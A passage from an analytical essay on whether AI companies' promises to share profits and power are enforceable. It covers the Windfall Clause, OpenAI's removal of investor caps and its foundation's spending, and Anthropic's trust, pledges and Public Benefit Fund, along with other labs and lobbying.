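Reputation can therefore hold a selfish company to a promise that is small or unlikely to come due. Once a large promise comes due, such a company will keep it only if a court can make it pay the full $200 billion.

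### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, tried to take advantage of this timing. They proposed that AI companies sign a legal commitment to donate part of any enormous future profits while such profits are still unlikely. The rate works like income tax, except that the brackets depend on the company's profits as a share of world output:

| Part of profits, as a share of world output | Share the company donates |
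|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues then estimate what this would cost a company that had, in 2019, only a 1% chance of ever earning so much. Assuming it would owe the same amount every year forever, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (They discount future money at about 10% a year. A rate of exactly 10% would give nearly $1 billion.) If in 2059 the company had an even chance of starting payments the next year, the expected cost would be about $2.4 trillion, and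 its directors would have a very strong reason to look for a way out.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the low initial cost also makes the clause legal. American directors have to act in their company's interests, but courts judge a decision by what the directors could have known when they made it. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, shortly after investors valued the whole company at $100 million. The options later earned him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running a company that small, but nobody could have known in 2005 that the options would be worth so much.

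Governments could tax the windfall instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better. But they argue that the clause needs the agreement of only a few companies, whereas a tax needs a political majority, and that money from the clause could go to people in any country. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way because taxes might not be enough if a few companies made monopoly profits.

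They hope careful drafting would prevent most accounting tricks for evading the clause, but admit that the clause probably can't stop a company that deliberately breaks the law. A company could also avoid paying without tricks or lawbreaking, because the clause applies to profits, and a company that spends all its revenue on research and rented computers has none. The owners described in the reinvestment argument would owe nothing as long as they kept spending this way. A charity that owned shares in the company would avoid this problem, since successful reinvestment raises the value of the shares.

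No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed the clause. Most would have owed little so far. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, when world output was about $117 trillion, so it would have owed roughly $150 million.

### How OpenAI's promise changed

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any responsible project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

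In 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company that investors could buy into. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. This was a kind of windfall clause with a very high threshold. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI would let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would rise to more than 600 times within ten years.

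OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025. The chair of its board explained in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would still control the company and would own about 26% of it, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation will also get more shares if the company's value rises enough.

Whether the public gained from this exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors and employees could have taken a hypothetical $1 trillion in total before reaching their caps. The comparison leaves out the foundation's right to extra shares.

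| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation is better off with its shares up to about $1.35 trillion, but above that the caps would have given it more. OpenAI thus gave up the part of its promise that mattered most if it succeeded on the scale described in its charter, and it did so when such success had become much more likely. This is what we would expect from a selfish company, based on the earlier example.

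OpenAI had other reasons for removing the caps, though. Sam Altman, its chief executive, argued in May 2025 that they had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. He also wrote that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. Investors were pressing for the change, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could have withheld at least $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. If OpenAI would have fallen behind without restructuring, the nonprofit's 26% stake may be worth more than all the profits above the caps would have been.

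Former employees, law professors and other critics argued in *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter from April 2025, that OpenAI had raised money, hired people and enjoyed public trust as a charity, and had no right to trade away what it had promised. They were mainly objecting to an earlier plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that plan in May after talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there.

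### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general had more power over OpenAI than its critics did, because a charity can't legally hand its assets to private owners for less than they are worth. Delaware's attorney general issued a "statement of no objection" to the final plan (Fortune, 2025), but only after OpenAI had accepted conditions.

OpenAI's binding commitments cover control as well as money. The foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a model's release. In safety and security decisions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before it makes major changes to how the company is governed.

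The foundation's directors still have to use these powers. The foundation and the company began with almost the same directors, and Delaware required only that, within a year, the foundation have at least two who weren't also on the company's board. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, had joined its board. The directors also face a conflict of interest, because nearly all the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI. If stopping a dangerous model lowered the company's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $14 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases.

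OpenAI's board tried to use its formal power on 17 November 2023, when it fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors put pressure on the board, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had fired him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). The directors had the legal right to fire him but could not run the company without its staff. If AI systems did the research, neither a future board nor a chief executive who ignored it would need to worry about a walkout.

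### What the OpenAI Foundation has spent

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million to just over 200 organisations that year, or 0.025% of its assets. The comparison is slightly unfair because the foundation started the year with $14 million and received its stake only in late October.

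The foundation's spending has grown a great deal since then. It approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It has promised to spend $25 billion, initially on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI. At $1 billion every eight months, approving the full $25 billion would take almost 17 years.

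The foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so it doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets a year, which would be about $8 billion. Neither attorney general has publicly set a deadline for it to spend anything.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic began as a company and has never been controlled by a charity. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

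Anthropic also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Because they gain nothing from a higher share price, the trustees should find it easier to put the mission first than the directors of OpenAI's foundation do.

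It is hard to tell how much the trust's members could do in a serious conflict, because the trust agreement isn't public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can resist outside investors better than it can resist the people who run the company. He also thinks its members look more like a good ordinary board than a group chosen to make AI safe.

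The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Unless a majority of them agrees how to use it, its votes follow the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three founders remain in the group that holds it. Until then, a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the group votes. The founders therefore don't need to keep their wealth to keep control, which should make it easier for them to be generous.

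### What Anthropic has pledged and paid

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the price the company set for its stock market launch. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei explained the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". In the same essay, he told billionaires to support well-designed taxes because otherwise an angry public would impose badly designed ones. This argument appeals to billionaires' self-interest, so an owner who no longer feared the public could ignore it.

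*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what the founders intend. If the founders change their minds, this wording makes it harder for shareholders to claim they were misled. It also leaves the founders free to go back on their pledges, as signers of the Giving Pledge are. Most of the Giving Pledge signers who have died did not keep theirs. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told ABC News that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks the sense of danger around AI could lead its donors to give with more urgency.

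The founders have had little chance to keep the pledge. They can't sell or give away most of their shares until as late as November 2027, although some may become available in the spring. But they could already have made the pledge binding.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its own shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November 2026, into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. But the shares carry almost no votes, and Anthropic owns the fund, has set no timetable for spending the money and has not yet fully explained who will decide where it goes.

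The employees' gifts may turn out to be the firmest of these commitments. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one an employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated that the scheme could produce about $76 billion at $95 a share. Once an employee moves shares into a donor-advised fund, the charity that runs the fund owns them and the employee can't take them back. Most employees can't move the bulk of their shares until 2027.

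Anthropic has also promised smaller amounts of cash. It committed $200 million to research on AI and jobs and $50 million to charities around San Francisco, of which the first $500,000 has gone out. It will spend $150 million on Claude Corps, which places young people in at least 400 nonprofits to help them use AI. Fortune (2026) reported that each host gets $10,000 and free use of Anthropic's model. The program could help the nonprofits a lot and also win Anthropic customers and allies, as company giving often does.

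### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have promised less money but sometimes shared more technology. Google DeepMind has put its predictions of more than 200 million protein structures online, free for anyone to use. Its founders also wanted the laboratory to have a legal structure that would prevent any single company from controlling its most powerful AI. Google ended years of talks about this in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal.

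In 2023 Meta began letting people download its Llama models, something Saige thought no corporation would ever release. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also wrote that Meta could afford to release them because selling access to models wasn't its business. In July 2025, as he began to write about superintelligence, he warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Nobody can take back the models people have already downloaded, but Meta never made a binding commitment to release the next ones.

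Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, with a legal duty to consider the public as well as profit. CNBC found that the company had dropped this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI didn't announce the change, and its owners didn't need outside permission.

### What the companies spend on computing and politics

These companies have promised to share much less than they plan to spend on computing. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, ten times the foundation's $25 billion programme. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic's computing commitments total roughly $800 billion, almost eleven times the value of its Public Benefit Fund.

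This is what we would expect if the reinvestment argument is right. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as both a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. But much of the computing serves customers, including people who use chatbots for free, so the comparison doesn't show that the companies are ungenerous. The same investment also raises the value of shares in a fund.

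The companies and their leaders also spend money on politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who want light national rules for AI in place of separate state laws. Meta put $20 million into a similar effort in California. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. Anthropic says it won't use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for politics.

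Anthropic has often lobbied for rules that would bind it. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans, while OpenAI urged the state to rely on federal and international rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also publicly opposed a plan in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. However, Anthropic already published much of what SB 53 requires, so it gave up little by supporting the law.

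### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's plan

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been privately circulating in Congress. The draft looked less demanding, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the provision on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

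The draft would still have let the government go to court, and a modest bill that passes may do more good than a strict one that fails. A less charitable reading is that Anthropic wanted credit for supporting regulation while replacing state rules with weaker national ones. The secrecy makes this reading more plausible, though companies often circulate drafts in private.

In November Amodei published a more ambitious plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause but would require a company that built a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

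Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Testing and paperwork do cost small companies more in proportion to their size. But the waiting period would set the leading company back the most, because its rivals could catch up while it waited. It would be an odd request from a company near the front that only wanted to protect its lead.

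The plan also resembles the agreement owners should want if they all want to slow down but fear each other. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is willing to accept evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants the rest of the plan to apply to the whole industry. This may be honest, but it means the rest of the plan doesn't bind Anthropic unless Congress acts.

Neither the draft nor the plan would require a company to share its profits. They could still affect who benefits, because a government that can stop a company from training a model is better able to tax that company.

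### Which promises an outsider can enforce

| Promise | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's control of the company | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion programme | Nobody can demand it by a given date, though the attorneys general can act if the foundation misuses its money |
| Anthropic's duty to balance profit and public benefit | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
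| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Mainly Anthropic itself |
| Anthropic founders' 80% pledge | Nobody |
| Employees' shares already in donor-advised funds | The charities that own them |
| Meta's future open models | Nobody |

The people these promises are meant to help can enforce almost none of them. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a listed public benefit corporation for neglecting its balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, that was about 23,000 shares in late November 2026. A campaign group could raise the money to buy them, but someone who had lost a job to Anthropic's AI would have no right to sue over the duty. The duty is also easy to meet, because directors only have to make an informed and disinterested decision that isn't wholly unreasonable.

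The attorneys general are stronger enforcers, and OpenAI's retreat in May 2025 shows that they can change what a powerful company does. Much of their power came from OpenAI needing their approval to raise money on the terms it wanted. They may have less influence over a company that no longer needs their approval. Delaware also gets more than a quarter of its revenue from companies that register there, and those companies can leave. Tesla moved its registration to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package.
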